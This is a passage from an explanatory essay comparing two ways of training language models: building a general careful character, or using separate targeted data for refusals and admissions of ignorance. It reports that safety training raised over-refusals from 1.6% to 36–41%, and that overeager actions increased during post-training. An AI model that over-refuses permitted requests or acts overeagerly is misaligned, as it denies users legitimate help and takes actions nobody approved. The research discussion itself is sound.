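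If harmlessness training made a model careful in general, it should also affect choices unrelated to refusal. For example, the model might become more likely to prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $120. Researchers could train two copies of a base model, one on harmlessness examples and the other on the same number of neutral examples, and compare their choices as the odds vary. Some gambles should favour the risky option so strongly that avoiding it is plainly a mistake. Otherwise, the result could reflect a habit of giving responsible-sounding advice. Even clear risk aversion would not show better self-checking, since a model can choose the safe option without examining its own reasoning.

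The main argument for training a careful character is that developers cannot write examples for every situation. Narrow training on bad answers can produce broad misbehaviour, so training on good conduct might also improve behaviour broadly. Anthropic found that rigor vectors became more active during post-training, which is encouraging, but overeager actions also increased.

Separate training data can also leave gaps. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 distillation. Both versions refused every harmful request stated directly in a text, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. Over-refusals rose from 1.6% to between 36% and 41%.

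Separate data let a developer specify what each behaviour should respond to. Fifty safety examples repaired s1.1's refusals, and a reward for "I don't know" addresses guessing directly. Using separate data seems the better choice for refusals and admissions of ignorance, provided the data include plenty of similar requests that the model should answer and the developer tests both behaviours after every stage. A general instruction to be careful is riskier here because duty to the user and avoidance of harm can conflict.

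The case for training a careful character is stronger for agents, because every kind of care gives an agent reason to check before taking a destructive action, and developers can anticipate only a few of the situations where checking will matter.
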